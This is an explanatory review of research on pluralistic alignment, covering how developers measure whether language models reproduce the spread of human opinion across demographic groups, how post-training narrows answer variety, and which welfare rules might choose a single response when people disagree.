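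PRISM participants wrote their own messages, so two people seldom rated the same response. The dataset therefore suits methods that track individuals, but not pairwise calibration, which needs several votes on each comparison. By contrast, one part of DICES, a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, has 120 US raters for every conversation, so the margin of error for an evenly split judgment is about 9 percentage points. MultiPref averages four annotators per comparison, so the observed share preferring a response can usually be only 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.

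### Training on every rating or on the majority's

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, tested the effects of keeping raters' disagreements in the training data. In the United States and Germany, 1,095 people each rated five responses to prompts about gender, using a five-point scale for toxicity and four other qualities. Each of the 1,761 responses had an average of 3.1 raters, who gave different answers about 85% of the time.

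The researchers then trained seven language models with DPO to be less toxic, handling disagreement in five ways. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the toxicity of the results from 0 to 1.

| Training data | Average change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| Most common rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

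Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information, but keeping every rating also gave the models more data. They had 5,475 toxicity ratings, compared with at most one for each of the 1,761 responses under majority voting. Requiring full agreement discarded even more data, probably leaving only about 260 responses.

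The amount of data can't fully explain why majority voting did worse, because averaging also leaves one rating per response and did about as well as keeping them all. Three raters with five options can easily give three different answers, and the researchers broke ties at random, which may be why majority voting did little better than using one rater. The experiment is good evidence against majority voting on small panels, but weak evidence for a distributional target, since averaging worked about as well and also reduces the ratings to one number. It measured how far toxicity fell, not whether the models represented the range of raters' views.

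The choice of raters had smaller effects. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'. People also disagreed a great deal within each group. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, agreement about toxicity was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives.

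### Candidate responses that are too alike

Comparisons can reveal only preferences between the responses offered. Suppose a user asks about government aid and both candidate responses argue for more of it. A rater who wants less aid may choose the clearer response, as a supporter would, and the two will appear to agree. Recording who the raters are or collecting more votes on the same pair would not reveal their disagreement about aid.

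*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that standard ways of collecting comparisons can make some preferences impossible to learn. According to Ali and colleagues' summary of its results, the preferences of 21 leading language models varied significantly less than those of 15,000 people in five countries. Taking candidate responses from several models, as PRISM did, may therefore still leave out views that many people hold. The paper proposes ways to sample more varied responses and introduces a dataset, Community Alignment, for learning diverse preferences. It does not recommend that models follow every preference they learn, and describes representing those preferences as an intermediate step.

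A developer can look for views missing from the candidate responses before paying raters. If a survey has asked about the same subject, people can sort the candidates by the survey answer each one supports. If, for example, 20% of the public wants less aid and no candidate argues for it, the developer needs to add one that does.

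## Testing a model group by group

To test a model, a developer compares its answers with those of real people, using questions or groups that played no part in training. A single average score hides several kinds of failure, so the comparison needs five checks:

| Check | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| Read out the distribution in the form the product will use | The model states the right shares but doesn't answer in those shares |
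| Score every group separately | Errors in different groups cancel out in the total |
| Look for answers the model never gives | A good overall score hides a missing minority view |
| Compare the error with sampling noise | A developer mistakes chance for a fault, or for progress |
| Compare the gaps between groups | The model invents, exaggerates or flattens group differences |

### Three ways to read out a distribution

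To measure a model's distribution of answers, a developer can read the probability of each answer option as the next token, have the model write out a string of answers and count them, or ask it to state the percentages. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) showed that these methods give very different results. The researchers told models how often a biased coin lands heads, then asked for a flip. The probabilities of "H" and "T" were far from the stated bias, even though the prompt contained the right answer. The results were much closer when the models wrote out 30 flips or stated the percentages.

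The same thing happened with real opinions. The table gives the average total variation distance from people's answers to questions about US politics, global issues and interest in books. A uniform guess scores 0.363.

| | GPT-4 | Anthropic's Opus | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentages | 0.229 | 0.226 | 0.244 |
| String of 30 answers | 0.278 | 0.325 | 0.328 |
| Option probabilities | 0.550 | – | 0.495 |

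Training a model on preferred responses tends to concentrate its probabilities on one option. Asking the same question in many fresh conversations samples from those lopsided probabilities. If the model writes a string of answers in one response, the earlier answers become part of its input, so it can vary the later ones. When asked for percentages, the model answers a factual question about other people and doesn't need to choose at random.

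Some of the gap between strings and percentages is unavoidable, because even 30 answers drawn from the true distribution would be off by 0.115 on average. If this sampling error were independent of GPT-4's error in stating percentages, the two would combine to about 0.26, close to the 0.278 for its strings. The same calculation for Opus gives about 0.25, well below the 0.325 for its strings, so Opus had a real problem producing answers in the right proportions.

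Stated percentages are therefore the right test for a chatbot that reports public opinion, but not for one that plays survey respondents. The percentages could also be more accurate. On the questions about US politics and books, paid online workers who guessed a group's answers scored 0.250 and GPT-4 scored 0.204. Meister and colleagues point out that nobody would base social science on people's guesses about each other.

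### Errors that cancel between groups

Wu and Bodhwani give a made-up question with two options, A and B, and two groups of equal size:

| Share choosing A | People | Model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| Second group | 20% | 80% | 0.6 |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The model has the groups backwards, but its total is exactly right. A model that ignored the group labels and answered 50–50 for both would also get the total right, and its group errors would be only 0.3. Giving every group the national distribution is a useful baseline, because a model that can't beat it has gained no accuracy from the labels.

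Errors can cancel within a group too. If a model gave every Republican the party's average answer on whether corporations have too much power, it would pass a test of party averages but miss the 19-point difference that Pew found between the poorest and richest Republicans.

The same problem arises across questions. A model can be right about how many people want more government aid and how many want lower taxes, but wrong about how many want both. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) therefore also compares the correlations between answers.

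A developer who then averages the group errors has to decide how much each group counts. Weighting by population can hide a bad result for a small group. Equal weights prevent this but give the noisiest estimates as much influence as the most precise ones. Wu and Bodhwani recommend choosing the average that fits the claim being made and reporting the group results alongside it.

### Answers the model never gives

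In Wu and Bodhwani's example of a missed minority, a subgroup splits 70–20–10 across three answers, and a model predicts 70–30–0, omitting the answer that one person in ten chose. A second model that predicts 60–30–10 has the same total variation distance from the subgroup's split, 0.1, but predicts the correct share for that answer.

Cross-entropy, the loss that researchers use to fit models to survey shares, distinguishes the two models. It is 0.83 for the second model, just above the minimum of 0.80, and infinite for the first. A simpler check is to list every answer that a reasonable share of people support and measure how much of that support the model reproduces.

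Small samples limit this check. Among 37 respondents, an answer with 10% support gets no votes about 2% of the time, and one with 4% support gets none about 22% of the time. So even if no respondent from a small group chooses an answer, some people in that group may still hold that view.

Judging a model by how often it predicts individuals correctly favors models that leave out minority answers. If 60% of people with the same profile say yes, a model that always predicts yes is right 60% of the time. A model that predicts yes for a random 60% of them and no for the rest matches the group's split exactly but is right only 52% of the time. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on four tasks, including party preference and attitudes to immigration, and gave them more and more details about each person. Predictions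 for individuals generally improved, but the match with the population sometimes got worse.

### The error a perfect model would show

Even a model that gives the true shares won't match a survey exactly, because the survey is a sample. On a yes/no question with evenly split opinion, a perfect model's average error is about 0.4 / √n, where n is the number of respondents. A survey of 1,500 people divided into 40 cells leaves about 37 in each, so the perfect model would show an error of about 0.066. Questions with more answers have a higher floor:

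| Respondents in the cell | Yes/no, evenly split | Four equally common answers |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0.066 | 0.11 |
| 259 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| 1,070 | 0.012 | 0.02 |

An error of 0.08 on a yes/no question is little evidence of a fault in a cell of 37 respondents, but in a cell of 1,070 it is more than six times the floor, which is the error expected from sampling alone. An average error well below the floor is also suspicious, because the model has probably learned these particular respondents' answers, including their sampling error. In that case, the developer should check whether the test questions were in the model's training data.

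Weighted surveys have a higher floor, which a developer can estimate by resampling the respondents, as Suh and colleagues did for OpinionQA.

Sampling the model's answers adds more noise. With 37 people and 30 independent answers from a perfect model, the average error on the yes/no question rises to about 0.10. Drawing more answers reduces only the noise from sampling the model. Wang and colleagues found that population scores settled once they had simulated 50 to 100 people, and that simulating more did not remove a model's systematic bias.

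### Invented differences between groups

A model can respond strongly to the word "Republican" without becoming more accurate about Republicans. Wu and Bodhwani suggest measuring how much the label helps:

benefit of the label = distance from the group's answers without the label − distance with it

A negative value means the label made the model worse. The result should also be similar when the label is reworded, for example from "Republican" to "someone who votes Republican".

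The most direct test for stereotypes is to ask a model questions on which groups agree. A model that shows a large gap between rich and poor Americans on corporate power is wrong, because Pew found almost none. This test needs large survey samples, because two samples of 37 people drawn from groups with the same distribution of views will differ by about 9 percentage points on average.

A developer can test all questions at once by comparing the size of the gaps between groups in the model's answers with the size of those in people's answers. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Emulate or Estimate?* with 59 economic questions from a 2019 Pew survey and six groups, including Democrats, Republicans and upper-income people. They compared three pretrained models, which had only learned to predict text, with versions of the same models trained further as assistants. The models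 answered in free text as members of each group, and another model sorted the replies into Pew's answer categories.

The gaps between groups were about 70% of the human size in the pretrained models and about twice the human size in the assistants. A 10-point human gap would therefore be about 7 points in a pretrained model and 20 in an assistant. By the squared-gap rule, group membership would account for 4% of the disagreement with a 20-point gap, compared with 1% with a 10-point gap. The pretrained models were also better than the assistants at ranking pairs of groups by how far apart they were.

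When Meister and colleagues asked five models to answer as Democrats, the models exaggerated how likely Democrats were to read particular books. They chose "very likely" 25% of the time, compared with 12% for real Democrats, and "very unlikely" 13% of the time, compared with 33%. Showing the models the group's real answers to five similar questions greatly reduced the error, so developers who have some survey data can represent a group more accurately by including it than by relying on the group's label alone.

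### Whose opinions early models reflected

Santurkar and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind in 2023, on nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They gave the models Pew's questions without naming a group, recorded the probability each model gave each answer option, and compared the results with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Every group's answers were closer to those of the US public as a whole than any model's were.

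The table shows how closely two OpenAI models matched people at each income level. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

| Family income | davinci (pretrained only) | text-davinci-003 (trained on human feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| $30,000–$50,000 | 0.790 | 0.698 |
| $50,000–$75,000 | 0.784 | 0.702 |
| $75,000–$100,000 | 0.781 | 0.705 |
| $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

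text-davinci-003, which was trained with human feedback, matched every income group less well than the pretrained model, davinci. The match fell by 0.109 for the poorest group and by 0.069 for the richest. As a result, davinci was closest to the poorest group and text-davinci-003 was closest to the richest, even though human feedback had not moved the model towards the rich. The differences between income groups within each model are much smaller than the overall decline.

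Santurkar and colleagues traced the decline to less varied answers. On most questions, text-davinci-003 gave one option a probability above 99%, and its answers were close to the most common views of liberals and moderates. For example, it gave more than 99% probability to approving of Joe Biden. On religion, though, its answers were closer to those of conservatives.

People aged 65 and over were among the groups that all nine models matched poorly. OpenAI reported that almost none of the annotators for an earlier feedback-trained model were that age, which may partly explain the poor match in its models but can't explain it in models trained without human feedback. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group usually improved the match slightly, but by about the same amount for every group, so the poorly matched groups were still matched worse than the others.

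These results describe models that are now several generations old. They are also based on option probabilities, which Meister and colleagues later found to be the least accurate method, so they probably understate how well the models could have described each group if asked for percentages.

### Income and the spread of life satisfaction

A much larger and more recent test, *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026), examines variation within each income group. It used 93,901 respondents from 66 countries and territories in the World Values Survey. In September 2026, six models received a written profile of each respondent, with details such as age, education, work, income, hardship, trust and religion, and had to predict that person's life satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 10.

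Life satisfaction is how people feel their lives are going, which is different from a value, such as a belief about what is right or what a government should do. The study therefore tests whether models reproduce the variety in people's life satisfaction, but not whether they reproduce the variety in moral or political views.

Powdthavee measured spread by the standard deviation within each of ten income groups, then averaged these with the same weights for people and models:

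| | Average spread | Shortfall compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.17 | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.64 | 24% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.02 | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.98 | 55% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.95 | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.90 | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.86 | 60% |

All six models gave less varied answers than people did, but they largely kept the pattern by income. Average satisfaction rises by 0.22 points per income step among people and by 0.24 to 0.28 in the models' answers. Poorer people's answers also vary more than richer people's. To compare that pattern despite the models' narrower overall spread, Powdthavee divided each group's spread by the average spread for the same source. Among people, the spread is 45% above average in the lowest income group and 15% below average in the seventh. In Claude's answers, it is 58% above and 17% below.

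The overall decline in relative spread was statistically indistinguishable from the human one for Claude and DeepSeek, and steeper for the other four models. No model matched the human pattern exactly. Claude, for example, made the highest income group 22% more varied than average, but the real group is about average. The match was also looser within single countries. When 65 countries were ranked by how strongly spread depends on income, the correlation between the human and model rankings ranged from 0.54 to 0.80.

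The models might have reproduced the pattern because the profile stated each person's income. To test this, Powdthavee removed the income line from 2,000 profiles, 200 from each income group. Claude's relative spread fell by 0.055 per income step with the line and by 0.054 without it. The pattern also remained in Gemini and DeepSeek, though somewhat flatter.

A second experiment with Claude changed only the stated income in each person's profile, trying all ten levels. Predicted satisfaction rose by 0.15 points per step, so the model did use the stated income. But the spread was largest at the two ends of the income scale and smallest in between, so its decline with income in the real profiles must come largely from other details. These include education, hardship and the social class people assign themselves, which are all related to income, so the profiles still indicated who was poor when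 the stated income changed.

Even a perfect predictor would have produced too little spread, because the instruction asked for the answer each person would "most likely" give and the models gave one answer per profile. If the profile explained 30% of the variance in satisfaction, perfect predictions of each person's expected answer would have about 55% (√0.3) of the human spread. Two standard statistical methods that Powdthavee trained on real answers also compressed the spread, though they kept much of the income pattern.

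The result is strong evidence against treating one prediction per person as a synthetic population, but weaker evidence about what the models would do if a developer asked for the probability of every answer. The models' ranking is also uncertain because they ran with different default randomness settings.

### How post-training narrows answers

Matched pairs of models give better evidence on where variety disappears. Post-training is the stage that turns a pretrained text predictor into an assistant, and it often includes training on human preferences. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, compared models before and after this stage on seven datasets, most of them about human responses. These are the Jensen–Shannon divergences from people's answers to the international questions in GlobalOpinionQA:

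| | Pretrained | Post-trained | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

Across all seven datasets, the post-trained model was further from the target than the pretrained model in 20 of 21 comparisons. The exception was a task about random draws from an urn. However, the pretrained models gave only about half their probability to valid answers. This weakness doesn't show in these scores because the researchers rescaled the probabilities of the valid answers to add up to 1.

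The last column shows the researchers' remedy, which was to train the pretrained models further on a large collection of tasks with varied answers, such as one person's survey responses or repeated draws from a distribution. Each example gave a description, then many answers in random order, and the loss counted only the answers. On new datasets, these models were closer to the target than the pretrained ones in 10 comparisons, level in 10 and worse in one, and they gave over 90% of their probability to valid answers. Their general abilities stayed near those of the pretrained models and below those of the usual assistants, so the method doesn't yet produce one model that is good at both matching distributions and general tasks.

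Because these scores come from option probabilities, they can't show whether the model has lost information about public opinion or merely stopped answering in proportion to it. Grief-Albert and colleagues tested both. When Qwen3-14B answered in free text as individuals, its error, measured by total variation distance, rose from 0.263 before post-training to 0.458 after it. When it stated percentages, its error fell from 0.236 to 0.213. The largest of the three model pairs showed the same contrast, while the smallest stated percentages about equally well before and after. Post-training therefore seems to damage models' ability to produce varied answers much more than their ability to describe them. Claude Opus 4.6, tested only on percentages, had the lowest error at 0.142.

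*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) reports that post-training removed half of the spread in answers to the World Values Survey, but the loss was uneven across populations. Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations kept 70–87% of their spread, while Nigeria kept 11%. Individual accuracy also conflicted with matching population shares, because further training on survey answers made predictions more accurate but narrowed their spread again. The most accurate model kept only half of the human spread.

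Naming a group in the prompt can narrow a model's answers further. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* counted how many of 193 questions a model answered the same way every time. The count was 10 when the prompt named no group, 17 when it asked for a liberal and 13 when it asked for a German. A model with separate components for each group gave the same answer every time on at most 7 questions.

However, not every model collapses into overly uniform answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) tested four small assistants on two American surveys and part of the World Values Survey. Three gave answers that were too uniform on every survey, while the fourth was closest to human variety before fine-tuning. Training on a little human data barely changed the three, but larger datasets brought the variety of all four models' answers close to the human level.

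A model's default answer and its ability to represent a named group can also change separately. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), a pretrained model already gave the liberal group's position on 82% of new political questions, and it followed a stated group only 46% of the time. Training on one side's answers made the default more one-sided and reduced the model's ability to follow a group. When the researchers then trained it to recognise which response matches which group, it followed the stated group 66% of the time, but its default stayed at 90% liberal. Detecting both the improvement and the remaining bias requires testing the model with and without a named group.

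### Judging fair divisions

Questions about how to divide things are more about values than questions about life satisfaction are. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) illustrate the choices with an example in which one person values three goods at 45, 20 and 35, and another values them at 35, 40 and 25.

| First person gets | Second person gets | Values | What the division achieves |
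|---|---|---|---|
| Third good | First good | 35 and 35 | Equality, with one good thrown away |
| First good | Second good | 45 and 40 | Neither prefers the other's share, with one good thrown away |
| First good | Second and third goods | 45 and 65 | The worse-off person gets as much as possible |
| First and third goods | Second good | 80 and 40 | The largest total |

They took ten problems of this type from a 2007 study of human choices and gave them to four models, 100 times each. People often chose the most equal division. The models rarely did, unless that division also left nobody preferring another person's share. But when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to pick the fairest division from a list, they consistently chose the equal one. Their failure to propose equal divisions may therefore reflect trouble finding them rather than a different standard of fairness, and a developer who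 used only one format would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) put models in the position of someone who receives a share. They reused the answers of 150 people, who had each judged ten ways of dividing ten items among four people, and gave the models the same questions in the same order. Models agreed with the matching person 55–67% of the time. The larger reasoning models did no better than the small ones, and GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest, agreed 61% of the time.

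Most of the models were stricter than people about which divisions they accepted. In one comparison, where participants saw only their own share of divisions that met moderate fairness standards, people accepted 80% of the shares and GPT-5.6 Terra accepted 33%. When the full division was visible, people accepted 86% and the model accepted 19%. The models made trades that benefited both sides in over 80% of cases, while people did so in under half. Unlike some people, most models never made a trade that helped someone else at their own expense. A negotiating assistant as strict as these models could turn down offers that its user would have accepted.

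The models agreed with people most often on very small and very large shares, where people also agree with each other. A low score on contested cases doesn't necessarily mean a model is wrong. If three people in four accept a share, a model that always accepts it will match only 75% of them, and no fixed answer can do better. Han and colleagues also trained two models on the human answers. One improved on some questions by moving towards the most common answer, and the other became much less accurate on questions about trading.

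They attribute this to the small dataset, which also has too few answers per question for a distributional test. The 1,500 human answers cover 372 questions, or about four people per question. With four respondents and evenly split opinion, even a perfect model would show an error of about 0.19, before anyone divided the respondents by income, age or party.

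## Choosing one action when people disagree

A developer can know exactly how opinion divides on a question and still not know what a model should say. Take the 54–34–8–4 split on education spending, which runs from "top priority" to "should not be done". If a user asks a chatbot whether the government should spend more on education, the developer could apply any of five rules:

| Rule | What the chatbot does |
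|---|---|
| Answer at random, in proportion to the shares | Argues for making it a top priority in 54% of conversations and against any increase in 4% |
| Present the range of views | Sets out all four positions and roughly how many people hold each |
| Follow the user's stated values | Asks what matters to the user and reasons from that |
| Infer values from the user's group | Assumes that a Republican does not consider it a top priority |
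| Apply a welfare rule | Gives everyone the one reply that scores best across the population |

### The case for and against each rule

Choosing answers at random, in proportion to each view's support, prevents a 51% majority from determining every reply, but it makes the replies inconsistent. A user who asked the education question twice would get two different answers 58% of the time. Someone who wanted to hear the case for "lower priority" would have a better than even chance of getting it within ten attempts. The developer could draw one answer per user and keep to it, but then two people with the same problem would get different advice by chance.

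A lottery makes most sense when people are nearly indifferent between the options, but forcing them to choose can hide that indifference. In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), participants who had to choose between two kidney patients overwhelmingly picked the one who had one fewer drink a week. Letting participants decline to decide, or flip a coin, changed the preferences they expressed. A lopsided vote may therefore reflect a difference so small that many people would rather leave the choice to chance.

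Presenting the range of views suits users who want to make up their own minds, but it may not help them do so. The 500 Americans in the study by Klingefjord and colleagues judged it wiser for a chatbot to help users articulate their own understanding than to give them a bulleted list of viewpoints. Presenting the range is also no use when a system has to act, for example by approving or rejecting a benefit claim.

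Following the user's stated values works well for personal decisions. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a user with little savings and no other job who, after a bad day at work, asks for help writing a letter to resign immediately. Someone who puts autonomy first would want the letter, while someone else might want the chatbot to go through their finances first. But this approach requires users to know that they can ask for different treatment, and their values may lead them to harm others. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an assistant promote its user's interests only within limits that protect everyone else.

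Developers could make this easier by offering ready-made settings. Mitic and colleagues asked 1,649 US participants from across the political spectrum to choose among five values in ten scenarios. Safety came first for 33%, honesty for 23%, autonomy for 19%, helpfulness for 18% and equity for 8%. None of the 23 language models they tested put autonomy or helpfulness first by default, although 37% of participants did. The researchers also proved that if the menu of settings is small enough, a developer generally can't both give each user the setting that fits them best and make the remaining mismatch equal across groups.

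Mitic and colleagues calculated that a menu of just two settings, pure honesty and pure autonomy, would reduce the average mismatch by 47% compared with all 23 models. They score fit by multiplying the user's weight on each value by the model's weight and adding up the results. For a user with weights of 0.4 for honesty, 0.3 for safety and 0.3 for autonomy, a pure-honesty model scores 0.4, but a model with exactly the user's weights scores only 0.34. They acknowledge that the 47% figure and the preference for pure settings depend on this formula, but report that their broader conclusions also hold with a distance-based measure.

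Group membership can help fill in missing context. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, give the example of a user who asks whether a contract is enforceable without naming a country. Guessing from the user's location is reasonable, and asking is better. Guessing a user's values is much riskier. In Pew's survey, 36% of Republicans called education spending a top priority, so the chatbot in the table would misjudge them. A chatbot that assumed every lower-income American wants more government aid for people in need would be wrong about 44% of them. Users may never notice such an assumption, and so never correct it. A low income is still a good reason to mention a grant the user may qualify for, because eligibility depends on the user's circumstances, not their opinions.

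When only one option can take effect, some welfare rule is unavoidable, but different welfare rules can choose different options.

### One decision for three income groups

Suppose a government is choosing between two AI systems for processing welfare claims. System A is faster but wrongly rejects more claims, and system B is slower and more accurate. Three income groups of equal size rate each option from 0 to 10:

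| | Richest | Middle | Poorest | Mean | Lowest rating | Mean, poorest counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 1 | 5.67 | 1 | 4.5 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A wins on the mean rating, and would also win a majority vote if people voted in line with their group's ratings. B wins under a rule that maximises the lowest rating, and under a weighted mean if the poorest group counts more than one and a half times as much as each other group.

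The ratings are invented, but people who depend on welfare do see such systems differently. *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024) asked Americans whether they would rather have a public servant or an AI program decide welfare claims, given 36 combinations of faster decisions and more wrongful rejections. Of the 506 people who answered from their own perspective, 21% were claimants, and in all 36 cases they were more reluctant than non-claimants to accept the AI. A plain average would mostly reflect the views of people who don't claim welfare. Tan and colleagues suggest giving priority to those most directly affected, who bear the harm and often know more about it.

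There is also a well-known argument for equal weights, from the economist John Harsanyi. He proved that a system that respects unanimous preferences must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities if the system and everyone it serves obey the standard axioms of expected utility and hold the same beliefs. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, but Harsanyi argued that they should be equal because a fair chooser would not know which person they would turn out to be. If that chooser is neutral about risk, A is better, with an expected rating of 5.67.

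The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment, the veil of ignorance, to defend giving priority to the worst-off. Someone behind the veil who refuses a one-in-three chance of a rating of 1 would choose B. Iason Gabriel applies Rawls's approach to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) and suggests that AI might have to benefit the world's worst-off people to count as value-aligned.

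### What the ratings have to mean

The mean is a fair comparison only if one point is worth the same in every group. The richest group prefers A by 4 points, the middle group prefers A by 2, and the poorest prefers B by 4, so A leads by an average of 0.67. If richer people use more of the scale, so that their 4-point gap is worth only 2 points in the other groups, the options tie. It doesn't matter where each group's scale starts, because adding 5 to both of the poorest group's ratings would leave A's lead unchanged.

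Under the worst-off rule, as in MaxMin training, those extra 5 points would switch the choice to A. Using the rule therefore requires knowing that a 1 from a poor person is worse than a 5 from a rich one, but the steps on the scale don't have to be equal.

Prioritarian rules fall between these two. They count everyone's gains but give more weight to gains for badly off people. One version averages the square roots of the ratings, which gives 2.22 for A and 2.24 for B, so B wins narrowly. But this version works only if both the levels of the ratings and the steps between them are comparable across people.

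Tan and colleagues argue that any such comparison between people needs a moral justification that utility theory can't supply. They still think comparison is possible. If one person's refusal to wear a mask would make someone else severely ill, most people would agree that the illness matters more than the inconvenience.

A developer might double the poorest group's weight because they believe each rating point represents twice as much benefit or harm to a poor person, which evidence could support or undermine. They might also do it because they believe poor people deserve priority even if a point means the same to everyone. Both reasons lead to the same calculation, but data about the ratings can't settle the second. Equal group weights slightly improved one method's estimates of national opinion, but that doesn't show the weights are fair. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic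 Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats the choice of whose interests count as a question of governance, which engineers can't settle alone.

The choice of groups matters as much as the weights. Suppose both parties contain the same mix of incomes, and people in each income group give the same ratings whatever their party. Each party's average rating is then 5.67 for A and 5 for B, so a worst-off rule applied to parties picks A. Some members of the poorest group could also rate B at 0, even though the group's average for B is 5.

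Asking the public to choose the rule doesn't fully solve the problem, because people disagree about that too. For *Built on Shared Knowledge*, the Collective Intelligence Project surveyed 1,041 people in 64 countries about sharing the wealth from AI, and 55% preferred giving more to fewer people in genuine need over spreading a limited budget thinly. A developer would need another rule to decide whether 55% is enough support to adopt that approach.

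### Aspirations above a fixed floor

Kazeev and Phan reject human preferences as the main target, whether averaged or kept as a distribution. They argue that many common preferences are harmful. For example, roughly 30% of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. They also argue that people's reactions in the moment often conflict with what they say they want, as when people ask for accurate and honest AI but reward replies that agree with them.

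Kazeev and Phan propose a fixed floor instead. Developers would train AI for competence, judged by results such as whether medical advice improves health, and would never trade away accuracy, honesty or respect for the rule of law. Above that floor, a model can adapt its language and manners to local custom, and it should present the range of reasonable views on real value trade-offs, such as growth against conservation. They object to a model expressing views below the floor, such as misogyny or tolerance of bribery, as often as people hold them.

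The point about flattery is a strong objection to targets built from quick ratings of chatbot replies, but it has less force against surveys that ask people for their considered views. Defenders of distributional targets can also accept a floor that rules out harmful answers. Sorensen and colleagues, who proposed distributional pluralism, already allow developers to exclude such answers, and any plausible floor would still permit disagreement on a question like education spending.

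The floor may also exclude less than Kazeev and Phan suggest. Physical punishment at home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions, and a parent who believes in it isn't being dishonest. To rule it out, a developer would have to judge parenting advice by its outcomes for children, and then decide which outcomes count. Kazeev and Phan treat the choice between contested goals as a legitimate value trade-off.

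Some of their evidence is also weaker than it looks. They cite a survey in which 68% of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services, but respondents may have been describing corruption without approving of it. A better example is that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said accepting a bribe is never justifiable.

Critics also ask who has the authority to set the floor. Kazeev and Phan reply that majorities have often supported discrimination, and that each part of the floor can be judged by something other than public opinion. For example, accuracy can be checked against reality and competence against results. This is convincing for factual claims, but less so where people disagree about what counts as a good result. In those cases, even someone who wants a floor can use a distribution to see how many people's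 views the floor overrides. Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish the floor with its reasons and let affected communities challenge it, and the distribution would inform those challenges.

### Preferences as evidence of values

Tan and colleagues object that counting preferences is not the same as finding out what people value. In their view, people construct preferences from deeper values, reasons and social norms, so a preference is evidence about values and should not be the target. They imagine a survey in which most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. The survey measures expected enjoyment, not whether users think such a model would be right, all things considered.

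In an example from *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026), a user typed a nonsense sentence, and two chatbot replies politely asked for clarification. An annotator preferred the longer reply. A developer might infer that people like detail, but the annotator wrote that the shorter reply seemed snarky and dismissive. Bell and colleagues used such explanations, along with people's general statements about how AI should behave, to write principles for a model. Participants preferred these principles to ones inferred from choices alone.

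The method groups similar statements in a way that protects small clusters of opinion, but then selects the most central principles as a rough substitute for consensus. A minority's principle could be kept in the grouping but left off the final list.

Tan and colleagues want people to negotiate standards for each kind of AI system, instead of having their preferences added up. A general assistant and a self-driving car would follow different standards because they have different roles, and the people affected should be able to reasonably accept each one. If negotiation fails, developers could use standards that people would hypothetically agree to, or let people run separate systems where this does little harm to others.

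The objection applies to what developers count, so defenders of distributional targets can answer it by counting the share of people who hold each value or give each reason, if surveys collect that information. Hypothetical agreement also requires someone to judge what other people would accept. If a developer claims that everyone could accept a standard, but most low-income adults reject it in a survey, the developer at least needs to explain the discrepancy.

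### The risk of freezing present opinion

Any target based on current opinion may remain in use after that opinion changes. In 1987, most Americans thought homosexual relations were always wrong. By 2016, an assistant built on that view would have been giving a judgment that most Americans no longer accepted.

Assistants might also slow such changes. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has a personal assistant that learns their values. At each step:

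new profile = (1 − λ) × old profile + λ × user's current values

pull on the user = α × (profile − user's current values)

The profile is the assistant's record of the user's values, λ is how fast the profile updates, and α is how strongly the assistant influences the user. Suppose a user's values shift by 1 unit while the profile still records the old ones. If α = 0.2 and there are no other influences, the user's values and the profile gradually converge. The user keeps a third of the change when λ = 0.1 and two thirds when λ = 0.4.

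The full model adds friends, personal experience and changing social conditions. It also includes "trust traps", in which people keep relying on an assistant because it agrees with them, even after the values they share with it no longer suit their surroundings. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that alignment should adapt over time and remain pluralistic. Their evidence comes from equations and simulations, and they assume that each group has one best set of values for its circumstances, which many people would dispute.

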